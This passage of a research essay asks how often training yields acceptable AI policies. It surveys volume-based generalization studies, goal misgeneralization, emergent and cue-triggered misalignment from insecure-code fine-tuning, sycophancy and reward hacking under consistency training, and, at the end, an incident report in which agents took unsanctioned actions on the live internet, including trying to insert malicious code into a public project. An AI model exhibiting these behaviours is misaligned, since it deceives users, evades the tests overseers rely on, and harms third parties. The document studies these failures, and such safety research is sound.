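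If that were right, P(A | T), measured by volume, would be roughly the chance that a training run produces an acceptable policy. In principle, one could estimate this chance without any training by drawing networks at random, discarding those that do badly on the training data, and counting how many of the rest are acceptable. If the hypothesis is wrong, one also needs to know which networks SGD favours more than their volume would predict.

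Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the idea that training resembles random sampling. In the strongest, the probability of ending at a given parameter setting depends only on its loss and its probability under the starting distribution. They think this is probably false for real networks. In a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, gradient descent moves much faster along the steep directions, so two settings with the same loss can have different probabilities. They find a weaker version more reasonable, in which SGD may sample unevenly within a low-loss region, but its chance of ending up in that region is proportional to the region's volume.

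### Networks trained to fail on new data

Volume can explain generalization only if some networks fit the training data but generalize poorly, and SGD avoids them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such networks by "poisoning" the loss. They kept the usual penalty for wrong answers on the training examples and added a penalty for right answers on a separate set of examples from the same source.

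Huang and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network and a poisoned one, with the same architecture and starting values, both got every training image right, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on new images and the poisoned one scored 28.2%. In a simpler problem with two classes, they started the poisoned training from points along the path that SGD had taken, and found bad networks close to all of them. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%, while SGD reached 98.5%.

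The training method made less difference. Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier with 13 methods, two of which didn't use gradients. With all 13, the classifier did far better on new images than a linear model that also fitted its training data perfectly. This suggested to them that the shape of the loss across parameter space explains much of the classifier's success on new images.

Huang and colleagues found that the good networks sat in wide valleys, where small changes to the parameters did little harm, and the bad ones in narrow valleys. The widths didn't look dramatically different, but volume grows as width raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 270,000 parameters, a valley that is 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume. For the house numbers, they estimated that the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude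 larger in volume than those around bad ones.

Each estimate covers the region around one network, so it doesn't measure how many such regions there are. Bad regions would have to outnumber good ones by more than 10^10,000 to one to fill more space overall. Numbers this large are common in the subject. Among the functions that fit the training data in the addition example, those that fail on most other sums outnumber the rest by far more than that.

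### Comparing SGD with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this problem by comparing how often SGD and random sampling produce each function. Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time from new starting values, and stopped each run once it got all of them right. They recorded how the network labelled 100 new images, which can be labelled in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways.

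Next they estimated how often each labelling would come up if they drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that got all 10,000 images right. Actually drawing networks this way would almost never produce one that qualified, so they used Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the simulated random sampling got 1.61% wrong.

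If every labelling had been equally likely, over half the draws would have misclassified between 47 and 53 of the 100 images, and the chance of three errors or fewer would have been about 1 in 10^25. Drawing parameters at random is therefore very different from drawing answers at random, which supports Hubinger's objection to the parody about overfitting. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because their architecture gives simple functions more of the parameter space, and that SGD has only a secondary effect.

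The experiment is less informative about rare policies. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended in labellings that never appeared among the million simulated draws, and a million draws will usually miss a labelling with a probability of one in a billion. Two methods could therefore agree about typical behaviour but differ greatly in how often they produce a rare, dangerous policy, a difference that matters most under the no-catastrophe standard.

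In the next major test, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew networks by guess and check. They set every parameter at random, checked whether the network got all the training examples right, and started again if it didn't. This works only with very little data. If a random network had an independent 1 in 2 chance of getting each example right, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 would take over 4 billion. They found that, with so few examples, the guessed networks did about as well on new data as the ones they trained with SGD.

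### Separating the effect of SGD from that of the architecture

This agreement depended on the size of the networks' starting values. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image classifiers for each method, which had to tell handwritten zeros from sevens after seeing 16 examples. When they drew the starting values uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, guess and check scored 82.8% on new images and SGD scored 83.6%. With the smaller starting values that developers normally use, SGD scored 96.3%, while guess and check did no better than before.

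This is because multiplying all the weights in one layer by the same positive number changes how confident these networks are but not which answer they prefer. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, which uses only the preferred answer, but it strongly affects SGD. A network with large weights becomes very confident as soon as it gets every training example right, so its loss and the slopes of the loss are nearly zero, and SGD almost stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps going and moves the boundary between the two classes further from the training examples, which helps the network classify new images.

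Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that got every training example right, and SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. They conclude that networks that generalise well take up only a small part of the volume that fits the training data, and that SGD finds them anyway. Using volume as the base rate, we would have predicted about 17 errors per 100 new images, but networks from properly set up training made fewer than 4.

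Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening the layers improved SGD's results but had almost no effect on guess and check, and it didn't change the chance that a random network fits the training data. Belrose and Pope had cited the success of wide networks as evidence against counting arguments, and in these experiments that success came from SGD, not from volume. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, while SGD's results either got worse too or stayed about the same. They attribute that effect to the architecture and don't claim that extra layers would hurt with more data.

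### The amount of training data

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images in their experiments, while Peleg and Hein used a few dozen at most, which may help explain why their results disagree. Pakman (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined dataset sizes in between because of a similar disagreement among earlier experiments. Random sampling had given poor results in one set, while another set, which borrowed simulation methods from molecular physics, had supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman used a sampling method that estimates how much of the parameter space has each combination of training and test accuracy. In Pakman's binary networks, the advantage of SGD-like training over random sampling generally shrank as the amount of training data grew.

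A simple calculation suggests why. A network that gets a fraction e of examples wrong has a chance of (1 − e)^n of getting all n random training examples right. Suppose that networks with a 20% error rate fill a million times as much space as networks with a 1% error rate. Among networks that fit 16 examples, the worse ones still fill about 33,000 times as much space as the better ones, but among those that fit 100, the better ones fill about 1,800 times as much. A random draw from the networks that fit all 100 examples is almost as good as training, because the data has removed nearly all the bad ones.

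Real training runs use far more than 100 examples, so this is encouraging for using volume to predict how well a network will do on ordinary new data. It doesn't help with policies that behave badly only in situations missing from training, because more data of the same kind wouldn't rule them out. Their volume relative to acceptable policies would therefore stay the same.

### Measuring the region around one network

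Guess and check is infeasible for large networks, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate the size of the region around it in which networks behave almost the same. They call the chance that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in this region the "local volume".

They count a nearby network as "almost the same" if its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained one, over a sample of inputs, is below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The region contains every parameter setting reachable in a straight line from the trained network without crossing this limit. They weight the region by the Gaussian starting distribution because its ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if an image classifier never receives anything from one pixel, the weights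 attached to that pixel can take any value without changing the classifier's behaviour.

The method picks a random direction u and measures the distance r(u) to the edge of the region. Ignoring the Gaussian weighting, the volume is

volume = V_n × average of r(u)^n

where n is the number of parameters and V_n is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is π times the average squared radius, which for a circle is the familiar πr². Huang and colleagues had used the same formula, with a limit on the loss instead of the divergence.

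In high dimensions, a few random directions almost always give a volume estimate that is far too small. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the distance r to the edge is 2 in one direction out of every million and 1 in all the others. The average of r^1000 is then about 10^295, nearly all of it from the rare long directions. A sample of 100 directions has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a long one. Otherwise every measurement is 1, so the estimated average is also 1, which is too small by about 295 orders of magnitude. The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but only because rare samples give enormous estimates.

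The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a very confident lower bound, and judge any correction by how much it raises the estimate.

They correct for this by trying long directions more often. They stretch each random direction u into v = Pu, where the matrix P lengthens directions that are likely to be long and shortens the others, without changing volumes. They then measure the distance r along v and replace r^n in the average with (r/|v|)^n, which cancels the effect of choosing long directions more often. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and P matched its shape, a single measurement would give the exact volume.

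For larger networks, they get P from Adam, a widely used relative of SGD that keeps a running average of each parameter's squared slope. If a parameter's slopes have been small, one can usually change it a lot without much effect. Using this P raised their estimates far more than sampling additional random directions plausibly could have. But on a network with 4,810 parameters, they were surprised that a correction based on much fuller information about the region's curvature barely helped. They say it is still unclear how close any of their estimates are to the true volumes.

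### What the comparison with a poisoned network shows

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one trained normally and one poisoned as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, with or without the correction. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, but fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's results on the poison set and on other new images began to diverge sharply.

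As with programs, a network that fills less of the space has a longer description. The poisoned network had to learn both the usual task and when to get things wrong, so it isn't surprising that it needed more bits.

The most interesting result for alignment is that the difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured behaviour only on normal training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. They hope such measurements will eventually help detect scheming or other unwanted hidden behaviour. But a poisoned network has to learn many wrong answers, whereas a schemer might need only the few extra bits that Byrnes expects.

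### A chance of one in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the local volume of Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They put the chance of drawing it at random from its starting distribution, to within 0.01 nats, at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

This is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, or about 1.2 billion bits. They compare it to picking the right atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

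The true probability is probably higher than this figure, given how the method works. The estimate comes to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. This may mean the method is missing a lot of volume, although trained values far from the starting distribution would also lower the probability.

The estimate also covers only the region around one network, although other parameter settings give the same behaviour. Some of these settings come from swapping internal units, but including them would make little difference here. A layer of 1,024 units can be arranged in about 10^2,640 ways, so even twenty such layers would reduce the exponent of 360 million by only about 53,000. Settings that produce similar behaviour in a quite different way might add far more volume, but the method doesn't count them.

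The figure isn't evidence about alignment, because an equally capable model with worse behaviour would also have an astronomically small chance. Only the ratio between the two chances would matter.

### Minima that are small but generalise well

Work on volume often combines the claim that training favours large regions with the claim that networks in large regions do better on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested these claims separately in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on the same small dataset stays below 0.1. A minimum is called "flat" if this region is wide and "sharp" if it is narrow.

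One of their tasks was to recognise handwritten digits. A network trained on all 60,000 images scored 97.7% on new ones, and a network trained on only 60 scored 67.5%. Both fit the 60 images. When Fan and colleagues measured both networks' regions on those 60 images, the better network had the smaller region, so larger regions don't always generalise better.

The result supports the claim that training favours networks whose regions have more volume. Training on 60 images produces the network with the large region, even though a much better network fits the same images. Adding data shrinks nearly all the regions, but those around the worse networks shrink faster, until the better network's region is the largest. Fan and colleagues found this pattern at every dataset size they tried on four image-recognition tasks.

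Poisoned networks still almost always had smaller regions than normal ones, even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original data. So most sharp minima are probably bad, but a few are better than any flat minimum that training finds. Among networks trained on the same data, volume was still somewhat related to quality. For instance, a method designed to find flat minima found larger regions and slightly better networks.

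Two other tasks didn't fit the pattern. One was separating points arranged in a spiral, and the other was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With enough data, training sometimes found networks with smaller regions than other networks that also fit the data, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, which together fill a lot of space. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a large region counts in its favour and a small one can be explained by assuming that there are many more like it. Testing that explanation would require the total volume of each kind of network, which the method doesn't measure.

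Networks trained on modular arithmetic also showed grokking, in which a network starts doing well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. When Fan and colleagues trained for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500, the training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new problems rose sharply and the local volume around the network shrank. Earlier research suggests that the final network uses a simple method that exploits the cyclic pattern of modular arithmetic. If so, a simple solution can have a small local volume, and measuring volume does not necessarily measure simplicity.

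So in a counting argument, knowing which policies fill the most space wouldn't by itself be reassuring. With 60 training images, training favours networks that get a third of new digits wrong. If the examples that bear on an AI's motives are similarly few or uninformative, volume could favour a policy that fits them in an unintended way, even if a better policy fits them equally well.

### What it would take to compare aligned and misaligned policies

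Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates what volume contributes from what training contributes. Let G be the acceptable parameter settings and B the unacceptable ones, and suppose that all of them do equally well in training. Then

log₂ [P(G) / P(B)] = log₂ [μ₀(G) / μ₀(B)] + log₂ [d(G) / d(B)]

The probability P that training ends in a given set is μ₀ × d, where μ₀ is the set's share of the starting distribution and d is how many times as likely training makes the settings in the set, on average, as they were under the starting distribution. If unacceptable settings fill 2^20 times as much space but training favours acceptable ones by a factor of 2^25, training is 2^5, or 32, times as likely to produce an acceptable policy as an unacceptable one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that, for suitable choices of the two sets, the difference in volume should be larger than the difference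 due to training, even at the end of training. Their experiments don't establish this for aligned and misaligned policies.

To estimate the volume term, researchers would first need a way to tell which settings belong in G. They know the right answer for every test image of a digit, but for a capable AI they would need a stated standard and evidence about its behaviour on inputs that give it a real opportunity to do harm. The choice of inputs also determines what a local volume means. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose compared behaviour on 20 passages of text. A region defined by ordinary text might contain two models that behave the same on that text but differently when they could seize power, so the sample would have to include inputs on which acceptable and unacceptable policies differ.

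One would also need the total volume of each set, including regions that nobody has found. Researchers can deliberately make unacceptable models, as Huang and colleagues did with poisoning, and measure the region around each. But a model trained with a special penalty may not resemble the unacceptable models that ordinary training would produce, which might fill more space.

The estimates would also have to be extremely precise. A difference of 10 bits turns an even chance into about 1 in 1,000. Ten bits is less than one part in a hundred million of a 1.2-billion-bit total, while individual measurements by the current method vary by thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude. Some of the error might cancel when the two models are very similar. The poisoned classifier was easy to distinguish because the difference was so large, but there is no reason to expect aligned and misaligned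 models to differ by as much.

The training term is a separate problem, and Peleg and Hein's results show that it can be large. SGD produced networks with a wide margin between the classes far more often than their volume would predict. That bias helped with digits, but it isn't clear which of an AI's possible motives it would favour. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting values from which training leads to a given behaviour. The share of starting values in that set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so measuring it would cover both terms at once.

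A cruder way to estimate the same probability is to train many models and count the outcomes, as Mingard and colleagues did with their million runs. If 1,000 independent runs produced no unacceptable model, we could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. This method doesn't require measuring volume, but a thousand runs of a frontier model would be far too expensive. The count would also be wrong if some of the models were schemers that passed every test.

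## Experiments on which behaviour training selects

Researchers can also study which policies training favours without measuring volumes. They train a model on data that several policies in the training-fit set T fit equally well, then test it on inputs where those policies respond differently. The test shows which kind of policy a real training run produced. The method detects only differences that the experimenters think to test for, because a test can't separate two policies that agree on all of its inputs.

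### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, a program generates a new level each time, with enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to reach the coin, which is worth 10. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so the AI agents learned to run there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment and calls the failure goal misgeneralisation, because in new levels after training the agents still dodged obstacles competently but used that skill for something other than reaching the coin.

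An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the real coin more often than that, so they might have learned to pursue it a little. *CoinRun* (2023) makes this doubtful. It compared a trained agent with one that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

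Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels largely corrected this, and moving it in more levels helped further. With 2% moved, an agent that always ran to the end would still earn at least 98% as many points as an equally skilful one that looked for the coin. So whether "go to the end" still belongs to T depends on how strictly one defines a good score, but training moved away from it anyway.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another version of the experiment, in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. It had never seen a coin further left, so its training didn't rule out strange behaviour there. This is further evidence against a uniform draw from T.

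Unintended policies don't always disappear so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always worked.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted the training perfectly, so giving each rule equal weight would have predicted an even split. The 89% is a share of test mazes, so it doesn't mean that 89% of training runs would produce an agent that prefers yellow.

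A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which used up one key each. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means to the reward.

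The CoinRun agent didn't have one consistent unintended goal. The training method used an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how good each situation was. The critic gave the highest value to being next to the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. This is evidence against the picture of a single goal slot that Belrose and Pope criticise, at least for small game-playing agents.

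### Emergent misalignment

Similar experiments on language models use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without any warning. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result the team called emergent misalignment. At least two policies fit the training data. A model could write insecure code but otherwise behave normally, or it could be harmful in general, and the fine-tuned models ended up closer to the second policy.

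*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control used the same insecure answers as the main experiment, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment found there. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without the assistant having bad intentions.

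Other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, have a similar effect. However, malicious content may not fully explain this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on an online forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Good answers shouldn't teach a model to be malicious, so some of the effect may come from fine-tuning overwriting the model's earlier safety training.

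The misalignment also varies by question. Zhang and colleagues found that average scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions, on a scale where higher scores mean less harmful answers. The overall rate therefore depends on which questions researchers ask. It also depends on how they grade the answers, usually with another language model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the grader or the cut-off substantially changes the measured rate for identical answers.

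Small changes in the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of how long the answers were. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could again make the models misaligned, realign them and repeat the cycle. Many teams have produced emergent misalignment, but how large and permanent it is in one experiment is weak evidence of how large and permanent it will be in the next.

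### The general solution and the narrow one

A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well would also fit Betley and colleagues' training data, yet fine-tuning tends not to produce one. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one and found the general one much easier to reach. The paper compared their efficiency, meaning how large a change to the parameters each needs to fit the data, and their stability, meaning how well each survives small disturbances to the parameters.

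This comparison comes close to directly measuring which policy training favours, since both solutions fit the same narrow data and start from the same model. The result also fits the volume hypothesis, because a solution that tolerates larger disturbances fills more of the nearby parameter space.

A simple model shows how much the size of the change could matter. Suppose fine-tuning were like a random draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on the starting model, with spread σ. If the general solution is a distance d_g from the starting model and the narrow one is a distance d_n, the ratio of their probability densities is

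exp[(d_n² − d_g²) / 2σ²]

With d_g = 5σ and d_n = 6σ, the general solution has about 245 times the density of the narrow one, a difference of about 8 bits, even though it is only a sixth closer. Real fine-tuning isn't a random draw, but the example shows why a modest difference in distance can matter. It also shows that the relevant measure depends on the starting model. A chatbot has learned from a great deal of human writing about villains, so a solution that is easy to reach from it might be hard to reach from random parameters.

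Zhang and colleagues tried to find a better solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. Some schedules repeatedly increased the step size, which could move the model from one minimum to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment gap in such pairs shrank as they asked more test questions, so the apparent differences were probably mostly noise. They concluded that the runs had reached either the same minimum or different minima with the same problem. They tested only one model and one dataset this way, and changing the step size may be a poor way to look for a narrow solution.

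In the addition example, a program that added correctly except in certain cases needed extra bits to encode the exceptions, so a preference for short programs favoured the correct rule. Every answer in Betley and colleagues' data is bad, so a model may need extra complexity to represent good behaviour outside coding as an exception. If so, the same preference for rules without exceptions would favour bad behaviour outside coding too.

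### Fixes that leave a trigger behind

Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data rules out a policy of being harmful everywhere, but a policy of being harmful only in certain contexts may still fit. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 recipes, in which the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the others were harmless. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of the two and then asked them questions unrelated to recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

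They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. For these models, the cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with and without a cue in this and two other experiments.

| Training | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
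| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row is one of Betley and colleagues' original controls, which had seemed not to cause misalignment. The cue was a note saying the question was for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

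A test that rarely includes the cue could easily miss this misalignment. If one prompt in a thousand resembled the coding prompt, and GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture behaved perfectly on the rest, only about one answer in 4,500 would be misaligned. But someone who always used the model to fill in Python templates would get a misaligned answer more than a fifth of the time on questions like those in the test.

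Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this suppresses misalignment when there is no system prompt, but that harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be as truth-seeking as possible, could bring it back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model.

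Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. Inoculating ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this behaviour in nine of them. However, the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was given again, and it was still substantial when the models were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. These models differed only in their random seeds, so even a complete description of the data may not determine which policy a training run produces.

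These experiments use data that few developers would choose, and the remedies still helped. For example, 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%. In another test, GPT-4.1 gave about half as many misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt when its training data came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of a different model. Using the model's own outputs is probably closer to how developers use the method. The experiments do show, however, that a model can get a clean result on standard questions and still have the unwanted policy.

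### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or across several attempts at the same input. It needs few labels from people because it uses the model's own outputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of it on 108 models, each of which they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults.

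They produced one of the faults, sycophancy, by training models on examples in which a user proposes a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and the assistant confirms it. A model could fit this data by confirming only correct solutions or by confirming whatever the user says. The trained models often confirmed wrong solutions as well.

Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs, where 50% would indicate no systematic effect. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs. It reduced a fault based on misleading correlations in restaurant reviews in 50% of runs, and sycophancy in only 25%. One version of the training lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raised the rate of sycophancy by 19.

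Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. A sycophantic model tends to follow the same pattern of agreement and praise however it is prompted, so making it more consistent reinforces the pattern. Reward hacking takes many forms that vary from one answer to the next. But much of the improvement came from training each model on one of its own answers to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. With that training alone, sycophancy barely changed, but reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, though the average reductions were small.

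The starting model also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama models trained only to predict text, but had almost no net effect on versions of the same models also trained to follow instructions. Earlier research had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy in normally aligned models. The same method can therefore move a model toward or away from acceptable behaviour, depending on what the model already does.

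Reducing one fault could also make another worse. Africa and Mani tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The average was still low, but someone who measured only reward hacking would have missed the increase.

### How often attempts to improve a model succeed

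Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, searched for training methods on a much larger scale. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 propose 1,601 methods for reducing ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each method trained a small model for about half an hour, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

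The best method's score is weak evidence of how well a typical method works. Each fault had roughly 150 scored methods, and if their scores had differed only by random noise, the best would still have been more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and the unseen tests partly check for it.

Two further runs, in which the agents worked on all ten faults at once in larger models, give a better idea of how often an attempt succeeds. All ten faults improved in 116 of 340 attempts (34%) in the first run and 141 of 227 (62%) in the second. These figures include attempts that failed other checks, mostly because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The fault that most often got worse was helping with harmful activities, which worsened in 135 attempts in the first run and 51 in the second.

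If training moved each fault up or down at random, only about one attempt in a thousand would improve all ten. Both success rates are far higher than that. But the faults probably share causes, and the agents could measure their progress and build on whatever had worked before, so the attempts were far from independent draws.

That search depended on good measurements. When Chen and colleagues scored one group of agents on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, the group's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same fault, that method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Some methods were worse than no training. One that barely improved scores on the deception benchmarks scored 8.1 in an open-ended audit, where lower is safer, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. A method from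 the middle of the ranking scored 5.4.

The most encouraging result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples created by another Claude model, it scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten faults, so this isn't evidence that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of the training.

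### Why these experiments don't give a base rate

Small changes in training data seem to have large effects, both good and bad. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels changed what most agents pursued, and modest amounts of data greatly reduced known faults in language models. Both results are evidence against the idea that acceptable policies are too rare for training to find. But training chat models on insecure code made them harmful in unrelated conversations, and when as little as 5% of the training mixture was insecure code, models still showed some harmful behaviour when a cue was present. This sensitivity helps developers only if they can tell whether a change has made a model better or worse.

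In CoinRun, the researchers could easily tell which behaviour training had selected, because they knew they wanted the agent to get the coin and could place it anywhere. Conditional failures were harder to find, because someone had to guess which cue would trigger them. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent fault like sycophancy, which consistency training tended to make worse. Chen and colleagues' agents need a test for a fault before they can reduce it.

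Neither reading gives the probability that ordinary training produces an acceptable policy. Let d stand for everything that goes into a training run, including the data, the starting model and the algorithm. The overall probability is then

P(A) = Σ P(d) × P(A | d)

where the sum covers all the ways developers might train a model. An experiment estimates P(A | d) for a particular d, which the researchers often chose because they expected a failure. It doesn't estimate P(d), the probability that a developer would train a model that way.

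Suppose that 40% of models are unacceptable when their training data contains a certain flaw, and 1% are otherwise. If 1% of developers' datasets have the flaw, about 1.4% of models will be unacceptable. If half have it, about 20% will be. The experiment that produced the 40% figure would be the same in both cases.

Researchers who want to study a fault also discard models that don't have it. Africa and Mani excluded the runs in which their first stage of training failed to produce the intended fault, and dropped a fifth kind of fault because they couldn't produce it reliably. This makes sense in a study of remedies, since researchers can't measure a reduction in a fault that isn't there. But if 100 attempts produced 60 faulty models and the researchers kept only those, every model in the study would be faulty, although only 60% of the attempts had produced the fault. Even that 60% would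 be the rate when researchers were deliberately trying to cause the fault.

GPT-4o's 22.3% with the coding prompt is the average rate of misaligned answers over eight questions and three training runs, so it doesn't measure the share of such runs that produce a misaligned model. All three models might be unacceptable under a standard that rules out any misaligned answer but acceptable under one that rules out only catastrophes. To estimate a base rate, researchers would need to fix the standard, sample training runs in proportion to how often developers carry them out, and include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

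## What tests and incidents show about models in use

In 2026 AI companies, a government institute and independent groups published many figures on how often current models break rules. Nearly all of these figures measure how often one model misbehaves across many runs, whereas a base rate of acceptable policies would be the share of models produced by training that are acceptable.

### Run rates and policy rates

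A policy's run rate, f(π), is the chance that the policy π misbehaves in a run drawn from some stated set of conditions. If a standard accepts any policy with f(π) ≤ t, the policy rate is the share of trained policies that meet the standard.

Suppose researchers train 100 models, run each one 100 times, and see misbehaviour in 8% of the 10,000 runs. Every model might misbehave 8% of the time, or eight models might misbehave every time and the other 92 never. If a standard allows no failures, none of the models is acceptable in the first case, but 92 are in the second. If the standard allows failures in a tenth of runs, all 100 are acceptable in the first case. The average is 8% in both cases, so it doesn't determine how many models are acceptable.

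### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

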